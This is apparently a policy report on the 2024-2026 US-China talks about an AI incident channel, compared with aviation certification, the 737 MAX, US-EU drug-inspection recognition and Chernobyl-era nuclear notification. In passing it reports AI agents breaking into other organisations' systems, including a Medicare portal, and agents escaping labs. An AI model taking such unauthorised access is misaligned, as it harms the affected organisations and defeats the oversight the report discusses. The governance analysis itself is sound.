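President Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023 and authorised talks between their officials. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

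Sullivan also thinks China's leaders cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about building the most powerful system, so the risk of losing control of one seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that they were so uninterested in the most powerful systems. Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, he said, and some have complained that they lack the computing power to catch up. Both men are American, and Chinese participants might explain the failure differently.

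In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The promise was probably easier to make because keeping it did not require either government to disclose anything about its models. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

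Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then named out-of-control agents as one of the main risks on which the US and China should reach a common view, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The Chinese delegation in Geneva had dismissed much the same concern two years earlier.

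### The September terms

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first round of talks in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the meeting, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two leaders reached no formal AI agreement.

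Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry published a single page the next day, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as light on details.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the Chinese and US accounts of what the two leaders agreed. According to the Chinese account, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to start a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. It said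 both leaders had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese ministry continued to write "AI".

On 10 November, Bessent said that the countries were setting up a direct way for either government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China's published summary did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel and a conversation about risks and benefits are therefore the only parts both governments have confirmed, and neither has promised to share test results or audit reports.

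### What the terms leave open

The public statements contain almost none of the rules an official would need to use the channel. Analysts interviewed by VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, suggested how the governments might fill some of the gaps.

| Question | Official statements | Analysts' suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | An AI incident; a "serious" one involving the sender's own models, in Bessent's version | An agent's unauthorised access to websites, or only serious physical or economic harm |
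| Who staffs the line? | Not stated | Technical staff at existing safety bodies or new regulators |
| How fast must each side act? | Quickly, in Bessent's version; no deadline | Leaders should hear soon about any threat to nuclear command systems |
| How does companies' information reach the line? | Not stated | Each country should first require large AI companies to report serious incidents |

The choice of trigger would affect which incidents the governments report over the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects an alert when an agent gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent got into a Chinese statistics portal without permission,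 as OpenAI's agent did with Australia's, the American government would have to send a warning under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's.

Bessent's phrase about a country's own models is also hard to apply to models with public weights. Suppose someone in a third country used a copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital. The model would be Chinese, but the Chinese government might not know about the attack, and if it did, it is unclear whether it would have to report it.

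Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that if American AI agents strayed into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how the American government, after sending an alert, could convince the Chinese government that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government could also pass off a real attack as an accident. The government receiving the alert would therefore want evidence, such as the agent's activity logs, which a private company would probably hold.

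### The November round

On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported in November that the two sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. As of 5 December, no public report showed that the meeting had taken place or had settled any of the open questions, though the officials may have met without announcing it.

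Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed to involve a human in every major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. If the agreement holds, it goes further than the 2024 nuclear promise, but neither government has defined a major operation or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It also does not help the two countries share safety information.

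The two militaries did more in the autumn. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But officials had made slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because members of the American administration disagreed with one another. An AI channel with no named working group is unlikely to make faster progress.

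### What each government can find out at home

Governments can share only what they know about AI incidents, and developers usually learn of them first. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, argue that the channel will be of little use until both governments solve this problem, because neither country's leading companies currently provide the necessary information. No US federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents, and the federal task force working on reporting is not a regulator.

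China's government has much more power over its companies, but it divides that power among several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services and recently called for monitoring of models' behaviour, safety testing, and safeguards against loss of control. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) also oversee parts of the field. The Ministry of Commerce handles technology transfer and exports. China has no central body that specialises in AI safety.

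China has fast reporting rules for cyber incidents. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other companies have four, compared with 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. However, the measures deal with harm to an operator's own networks, data and services. Like the Australian laws, they do not seem to cover a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's computers, especially abroad.

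The rules on registering models leave a similar gap. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the CAC. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern what a model writes, such as text that undermines state power, discriminates or infringes someone's rights. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. The agent in the Medicare portal ran on this kind of model, so a Chinese developer could have the same accident with a model it had never registered.

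According to Lee and Hedlin, some Chinese agencies also lack the technical capacity to judge the most advanced models. Many of the people who could judge them work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or inspect its internal logs. For now, the CAC and the planning agency have sent representatives to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the strongest models.

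Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that AI could have safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Even if China required such reports, they might be slow to reach the United States. Companies report cyber incidents to the CAC, its regional offices or other regulators, while He Lifeng leads the dialogue and officials prepare it within the trade talks. No published rule makes anyone responsible for passing a warning from the regulators to the officials who handle the dialogue.

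### Why each side suspects the other

On 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, expressed Chinese distrust, complaining that the United States promotes AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

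Chinese commentators argued in July that the American government wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected further American controls, according to Asia Times (2026). A Chinese official with these views could easily see a proposal for more testing before release as a way to delay Chinese models. Bessent did little to dispel that suspicion when he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

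American officials have the opposite worry, that restraint would hurt the leader more than the follower. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China wins concessions by pleading that it is behind. It reports that the American government now thinks earlier agreements on trade and cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. An American company that sent China a detailed incident report might reveal how its safeguards work and what its unreleased model can do. Exchanging test methods is less risky, since AISI already publishes its testing software, but some tests for dangerous capabilities would help anyone trying to build those capabilities.

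These fears are reasonable, but they apply much more to detailed reports than to a short warning. The Chinese government would need to know which systems an American agent had entered, when, and whether the developer had stopped it, but not the model's weights or training methods. Chan suggests that the two sides begin by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protect what they receive.

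### A symbolic line or a first step

Sceptics can point out that a telephone number is of little use without agreed instructions for using it. China and the United States already have military lines, but in February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. If officials would not talk then, they seem unlikely to answer a line with no agreed trigger, staff or response time. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

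Supporters consider such a modest start normal. LaRoche calls the line "a step in the right direction" and compares it with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. That history partly supports him. The 1963 memorandum that set up the Moscow hotline gave the line's purpose only as emergency use. The two governments had no specific duty to notify each other of accidental or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation until they agreed to one in 1971. But the memorandum did specify the equipment and cable route, so officials could at least send a message. No comparable details about the AI channel are public.

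The supporters' better argument is that a government benefits from sending this kind of warning. If an American agent damages a Chinese power station, the American government will want China to know that it was an accident before China retaliates. This helps explain why the White House agreed to alert China to incidents even though Politico reported the same week that it had asked American companies to keep new models from Britain. Giving an ally a model to test means handing over a powerful tool, while warning a rival about an accident reveals very little and may prevent a conflict.

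The same incentive also limits what governments are likely to report through the channel. A government has good reason to report an accident that the other side is about to discover, but much less reason to report an agent that a laboratory caught before it escaped. Chinese and American testers would learn a great deal from near misses about how agents fail, but a government that kept quiet about them would not risk retaliation.

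## Mutual recognition of aircraft certificates and drug-factory inspections

China and the United States have promised to warn each other about AI accidents but have not published who would send a warning or when. Regulators of aircraft and medicines worked out such details long ago, and they also often accept another country's safety check in place of their own. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators relied less on American certificates, but investigators in several countries kept exchanging evidence about the crashes. American and European drug inspectors took 19 years to start relying on each other's inspections, and now exchange full inspection reports.

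### Certificates for aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and makes each country responsible for the aircraft on its register. Under Article 33, quoted in ICAO's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, other members must accept a country's certificates of airworthiness if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An airliner registered in Kenya can therefore land in Paris without first passing a French airworthiness review.

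Mutual recognition of aircraft certificates assumes that every country checks its own aircraft properly, but some don't. The International Civil Aviation Organization audited 181 countries between 1999 and 2004 and found that many had problems with safety oversight.

Article 33 applies to individual aircraft in service. Before a country registers an aircraft of foreign design, it approves the design by issuing a type certificate, and bilateral agreements reduce the work this takes. According to a circular by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 1982), such agreements spare manufacturers from repeating the same tests for each importing country. The agency insisted that they were technical agreements, not trade agreements.

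The current agreement between the United States and the EU has been in force since 2011. The regulator on the manufacturer's side examines the whole design. The other regulator then issues its own certificate after reviewing mainly new or unusual features, differences between the two sets of rules, and areas that have caused safety problems before. The FAA does the full examination for Boeing aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it for Airbus aircraft. Each side accepts many minor changes and spare parts without further review, but either can act alone when it sees a danger.

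### Evidence from accidents

A certificate contains almost no information about how an aircraft might fail. Countries share that kind of evidence separately, under Annex 13 to the Convention. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and each of them may send a representative who can examine the wreckage and see the relevant evidence. The lead country sends the others a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final report within a year if it can. A country that disagrees with the draft can ask to have its comments appended to the final report.

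The only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents, and the annex restricts the release of cockpit recordings so that pilots and airlines have less reason to withhold evidence. Courts and prosecutors deal with blame separately. AI has no comparable system for investigations. If it did, Australia would have led an international inquiry into the Medicare breach, and American investigators would have had to hand over any relevant information they had.

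### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing another 157. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a wrong reading.

The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, and EASA approved it later that month. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one step, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS only in fragments. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. EASA reviewed only selected parts of the design, so it was in no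 better position to notice what the FAA had missed. Under mutual recognition, regulators around the world repeated the FAA's mistake in their own certificates.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the aircraft behaved in this way, and Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report within a month of the crash. Foreign regulators therefore had the facts of the first accident before the second, but they accepted the FAA's judgment that a directive was enough for the time being. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the estimate became public only a year later, when a congressional committee released it.

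Other regulators stopped accepting the FAA's judgment that the Boeing 737 MAX was safe after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and Indonesia followed the same day, while the FAA told other regulators that it was still airworthy. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain, EASA and India grounded it or closed their airspace to it. Canada followed on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data that showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA, which knew the design best, was among the last to act. It grounded the aircraft later that day, citing refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

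EASA then refused to rely on the FAA for the aircraft's return to service. It insisted on approving the design changes itself, reviewed the flight controls more broadly than the changes to MCAS required, and flew its own tests. The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021. EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker and temporarily barred the aircraft from some high-precision approaches. China approved the changes only in December 2021. The separate reviews delayed the aircraft's return and repeated some of the American work, but EASA's review also produced safety measures that the FAA had not required.

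Countries kept sharing accident data throughout. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France's accident investigators, who extracted the data for the Ethiopian team. American investigators joined the investigation because the aircraft was American-made. The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which included experts from China, Indonesia, Brazil and EASA. But when Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the US National Transportation Safety Board complained that Ethiopia had left out the board's comments, and published them on its own website.

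Aviation regulators could stop trusting an American certificate without losing access to the evidence, because separate rules governed how certificates and evidence were shared. AISI had no separate rule for evidence in September 2026, so when it did not receive Mythos 5.1, it was not entitled to other testers' findings about the model either.

### A threat against Canadian aircraft

On 29 January 2026 President Trump said that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally" refused to certify business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. He threatened to withdraw American certification from all aircraft made in Canada and to impose a 50% tariff on them unless Canada approved four Gulfstream models. Bombardier, Gulfstream's main Canadian rival, replied that its aircraft fully met FAA standards and that thousands of Canadian-built aircraft flew in the United States every day (Fortune, 2026). John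 Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told Fortune that withdrawing certification for trade reasons would be unprecedented.

Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026) reports that Canada's transport department wanted a solution that protected "safety and regulatory integrity", and that the minister denied interfering in certification. The department certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February. It certified the G700 and G800 eight days later, which let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). Trump's condition had been met, and he seems not to have carried out the threat.

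The two sides thus kept recognising each other's aircraft, but their certificates may now be weaker evidence that an aircraft is safe. Action News Jax reports that the FAA's approval of the G700 and G800 was conditional, because Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove that the aircraft work properly where ice may form in the fuel system. Canadian engineers may have satisfied themselves on this point, but regulators elsewhere now have to wonder whether they did, or whether ministers were mainly trying to avoid a tariff.

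### Why the drug agreement took 19 years

Drug regulators inspect factories for good manufacturing practice, which includes trained staff, proper equipment, reliable records and controls against contamination. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to rely on each other's inspections after a three-year transition, during which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would assess the regulators of all 15 countries then in the EU.

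Eight months into the transition, the FDA still had not decided how to apply the agreement's roughly 30 criteria to the European regulators, according to *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. FDA officials had not even identified which features of their own system a European one would need to have. The two sides also defined good manufacturing practice differently and kept both definitions in the agreement. The FDA expected the work to cost about $10 million.

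The agreement never fully took effect. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) gives two main reasons. The governments could not agree on how far to protect companies' confidential information, and the FDA was not convinced that every European regulator was competent. Its doubts grew in 2004, when ten more countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU.

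Two later changes revived the idea. A 2012 American law authorised the FDA to recognise capable foreign inspectorates and to share some trade secrets with them. In 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe EU audits of member states' inspectorates, which let the FDA see how each inspectorate worked instead of judging it mainly from documents.

### How the FDA tested each inspectorate

The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) replaced the previous 30 or so criteria with seven. An inspectorate must manage conflicts of interest, evaluate risks, oversee the factories in its territory, employ qualified inspectors, have enough resources, have the legal power to inspect, and be able to protect the public from bad drugs. Its procedures do not have to match the FDA's.

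The EU first audited each inspectorate against 78 indicators. The audit included a real factory inspection, and the FDA could observe. The inspectorate then sent the FDA the audit report, four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who wrote them, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire and a list of its factories. Once the FDA had everything in English, it had 70 days to decide. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), the agency assessed countries one by one because each has some discretion in how it applies EU law. The EU's task was easier because it had only one American agency to assess.

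Deadlines kept the FDA's assessments moving. The agreement could not start until the FDA had assessed eight inspectorates, and it would end on 15 July 2019 unless the FDA had assessed all 28. The 2019 deadline protected the smaller and newer member states, because the FDA could not recognise France and Italy and leave Bulgaria waiting indefinitely. Recognition began on 1 November 2017. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) shows that the FDA recognised the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline.

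That completed EU coverage for most human medicines. The FDA finished assessing the inspectorates for animal medicines only on 29 May 2026, and the arrangement still excludes human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

### Unredacted reports

American law required the FDA to black out trade secrets before it sent inspection reports to Europe, though the EU and most of its members could already send the FDA complete reports. A European inspector might therefore learn that a factory had a problem with a process but not what the process was.

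The 2012 law let the FDA share such secrets without the manufacturer's consent on two conditions. The agency must certify that the foreign government has the authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them, and it must obtain that government's written promise to do so. In August 2017 the two sides announced a commitment of this kind, but *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) notes that the FDA also had to sign an agreement with each country. It later obtained these agreements from all the EU's regulators of human medicines. The text agreed with European officials still gives the FDA some discretion, stating that it "may" provide certain trade secrets on request.

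Sharing full reports is unusual even among countries that recognise each other's inspections. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) compares 11 recognition agreements for medicines. Ten rely mainly on certificates, and regulators get the underlying report only if they ask. The eleventh, between the US and the EU, relies on the reports. A recognised inspectorate must send one within 30 days of a request, and each side must also warn the other of recalls, counterfeits and serious defects without being asked.

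A certificate shows only that a factory passed, while the full report shows which tanks the inspector examined, what was wrong with them and how the company responded.

### Inspections avoided

*Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that by December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. European inspectors had also carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 for them.

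According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), the FDA used European reports in place of about 100 of its own inspections in fiscal year 2019, more than 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023. The 2023 figure equals nearly a fifth of the 1,065 inspections the agency carried out itself that year. The agency was short of experienced investigators, and 58% of the factories registered to supply the American market were abroad, so skipping a well-run European factory left more time to inspect riskier ones.

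The savings have not grown steadily. Partner inspections reached 198 in 2024, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA*. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives only 61 for 2025 and does not explain the drop. The agency's own foreign inspections barely changed, from 540 to 546, so it does not appear to have made up the difference by sending more people abroad. However, it used a record 69 partner inspections that year to help assess applications for new or changed drugs.

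Mutual recognition has not ended duplicate inspections either. According to *More FDA Inspections again*, a notice for drug manufacturers, the FDA inspected more European factories in 2023 than in 2022, and about three-quarters of these inspections were of a kind that the agreement covers. Some duplication is unavoidable. GAO found that the FDA still inspects factories itself when a European report has the wrong scope, when it receives a tip from an informant, or when a product such as sunscreen counts as a drug in America and a cosmetic in Europe.

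These figures count inspections and don't measure whether patients are safer. Abdoo reports that a National Academies committee looked for evidence on recognition agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on how well they had worked.

The agreement has nevertheless survived Britain's departure from the EU. Britain would have lost its place in the arrangement, but a separate agreement with the United States took effect on 1 January 2021, the day after Britain's transition out of EU rules ended. The FDA had already assessed the British inspectorate, and leaving the EU did not reduce its inspectors' competence.

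### What recognition of AI audits would need

Countries rely on each other's aircraft certificates and drug-factory inspections when their requirements are comparable, they have tested each other's competence, the law protects the secrets they exchange, and either side can stop relying on the other. AI audits and government tests of models only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Aircraft | Medicines | AI audits and tests |
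|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable requirements | ICAO's minimum standards | Systems "sufficiently comparable", procedures may differ | Similar subjects, different definitions and thresholds |
| Tested competence | ICAO audits; US and EU regulators check each other | Observed audits, repeated every five to six years | Joint tests, but no procedure for approving a tester |
| Protection of secrets | Confidentiality terms; limits on releasing cockpit recordings | National laws plus written commitments | Mostly contracts between developers and testers |
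| Right to suspend | Any country can ground an aircraft | In writing and with reasons; own inspections always possible | Companies and governments can stop sharing without giving reasons |

The usual objection to recognising foreign AI audits is that there are no settled requirements to recognise, and the evidence largely supports it. Schwab and colleagues found that the twenty jurisdictions they studied differ in nearly everything except the subjects they address. They do not even agree on which models to cover. Of the 17 that define the models they cover, only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold, while Singapore considers only the kind of output. An auditor in one country might therefore certify a model against rules that have no equivalent in another.

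The drug agreement suggests a partial answer, because a regulator that accepts the other side's report relies only on the facts in it and does not have to accept the verdict. The FDA and a European regulator can read the same report and take different action. Their legal tools also differ. A European statement of non-compliance takes a factory's products off the market, whereas an FDA warning letter is only advisory.

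AI regulators could likewise accept each other's test results without agreeing on a common pass mark. Suppose AISI reports that an agent completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, with a stated computing budget and safeguards switched off. An American agency could consider that acceptable while the EU's AI Office demanded more safeguards, and neither would need to repeat the test. They would need to agree on what a report must contain and how testers measure capabilities, which is a job for standards bodies.

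Even this modest form of reliance depends on detailed reports. FDA officials told GAO about a foreign regulator, outside any recognition agreement, whose three-page inspection report had too little detail to use. Many published AI evaluations would also have too little detail for a foreign regulator, since readers often cannot tell which version of a model the testers had or what the developer withheld from them.

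*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends that certification schemes emphasise governance criteria that will last, such as ethics training for developers, and revise the technical criteria as the technology changes. Drug inspectors similarly look at how a factory controls its work, whichever drug it makes. Long before governments agree on how much danger from a model is acceptable, an AI auditor could check whether a developer monitors its agents, keeps their logs and investigates escapes. However, a company can have excellent procedures and still build a dangerous model. The paper also warns that a certificate can become a symbol with little practice behind it.

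The speed of AI development is less of an obstacle than it seems, because mutual recognition relies on assessing inspectorates, whose competence lasts much longer than any one product. The FDA needed almost five years to observe and assess the European inspectorates, while Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 within five months of 2026. But American officials could watch AISI test one model, read its past reports and examine its security, and then rely on its work on later models. The institutes' first joint test was a small step in this direction, since it uncovered a scoring problem in Singapore's results.

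An assessment would also have to cover AISI's cyber test of July 2026, in which agents acted against real organisations. Under terms like those of the drug agreement, the American government could have suspended its reliance on AISI's cyber tests, but it would have had to do so in writing, give objective reasons and discuss what AISI must correct. The White House's reported request in September followed no such public procedure.

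The 737 MAX points to a danger in recognising AI audits too early. EASA relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing, and almost nobody independently examined MCAS. Today's AI auditors also accept much of what developers tell them without checking it. If ten governments accepted one shallow audit, they would all miss whatever the auditor missed, whereas ten separate tests would give them several chances to notice it. The drug agreement reduces this risk by preserving each side's right to inspect any factory itself, and an AI agreement would need to give foreign testers the same right. That right would be hard to obtain while developers can decline to be tested at all.

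Governments may also lack a motive to recognise each other's AI evaluations. The FDA and its European partners had been inspecting some of the same factories in the same year, so recognition saved both of them money. Very few countries require developers to have frontier models evaluated, so there is little duplicate work to avoid. The EU's AI Act allows for assessment bodies from countries that have an agreement with the Union, but that clause concerns high-risk AI systems, not frontier models as such. If more countries made audits compulsory, developers facing the same test repeatedly would probably become the strongest supporters of mutual recognition.

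### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different use of the aviation model. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose oversight met international standards, and each certified country would regulate the companies in its territory. To enforce the standards, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

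The FAA assesses whether foreign aviation regulators meet ICAO's standards. If a country's regulator fails, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after Mexico had reformed its oversight. In the meantime, Mexican airlines could not add US flights because of their government's failings, which gave them a reason to press for reform.

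Certifying each country's oversight of AI would give international inspectors less need to see a company's weights or training methods, because they would examine the government's laws, staff and procedures. Countries could also keep their own rules as long as these met a minimum standard.

However, Trager and colleagues expect such a scheme to work as countries reach consensus on the risks and on minimum standards, so the objection about settled requirements still applies. Enforcement would also be harder than in Mexico's case. The FAA could restrict Mexican airlines because they needed the American market more than the United States needed their flights. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, and a small country that banned goods made with uncertified American AI would hurt itself far more than it hurt the American government. The import ban would probably be effective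 only if the United States or a large bloc such as the EU joined early.

Certification would not necessarily increase the sharing of safety information either. The organisation's inspectors would learn a lot about how each government oversees its developers, but an importing country might receive only a list of approved jurisdictions. It would learn what testers had found in a particular model only if regulators also accepted a duty to exchange reports, as the FDA and the European inspectorates did.

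## Nuclear accident notification after Chernobyl

Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a treaty to warn other countries about nuclear accidents that might affect them. Neither had to trust the other's regulators, because foreign monitoring stations could detect a large release of radioactive material whether or not the responsible government reported it. This also meant that a government gave up little by promising to report one. Governments promised much less about accidents whose effects stayed within their own borders, and they kept control of their own safety rules.

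### Sweden detects the cloud

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. According to the working record in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986*, officials told the Politburo on Monday that they had evacuated all but 5,000 of a nearby town's 45,000 residents, and that 130 people had radiation poisoning. The premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said that the cloud had reached Vilnius, nearly 500 km away, on Sunday. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a quick public statement. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway.

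At about 10 a.m. that Monday, Sweden's radiation authority heard that gate monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant had sounded an alarm as employees passed through. The plant evacuated most of its staff but found nothing abnormal inside its reactor buildings. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes what happened next. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of sensitive air filters it had built to detect nuclear weapons tests. At 12.15 it began to analyse a fresh sample from Stockholm, and the proportions of radioactive isotopes showed that a reactor had had an accident. Wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the institute had ruled out Swedish reactors and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion fell first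 on Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is.

The Swedish embassy in Moscow presented the finding to the Soviet authorities, who denied it, according to the Kyiv Post. Time reports that the denials lasted six hours, until a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion. The newsreader said an accident had damaged a reactor but gave no information about radiation or the cloud's path. The White House said the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels, UPI (1986) reported.

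On Tuesday, April 29, the Soviet leadership heard that the situation was "catastrophic" and the reactor practically destroyed (Vorotnikov, *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, 1986). The same day, a Politburo group approved separate texts for the press, the leaders of some capitalist countries and the leaders of some socialist countries (National Security Archive, *Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group*, 1986).

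The record of Monday's meeting does not mention Sweden, so the Politburo may have decided on a statement before it heard about Forsmark, without Swedish pressure. But Dobrynin's remark shows that the leaders already expected foreigners to detect the cloud, and Swedish measurements made it impossible to keep up the afternoon's denials.

### A narrow duty to warn

Soviet officials had helped draft the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 1984 guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. Asked what difference a treaty would have made in April 1986, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Experts from 62 countries drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in under four weeks. IAEA members adopted it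 on 26 September 1986, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, requires a warning only when an accident meets three conditions:

- A reactor or another listed facility or activity has released radioactive material or is likely to.
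- The material has crossed a border or may do so.
- The release could be significant for radiological safety in another country.

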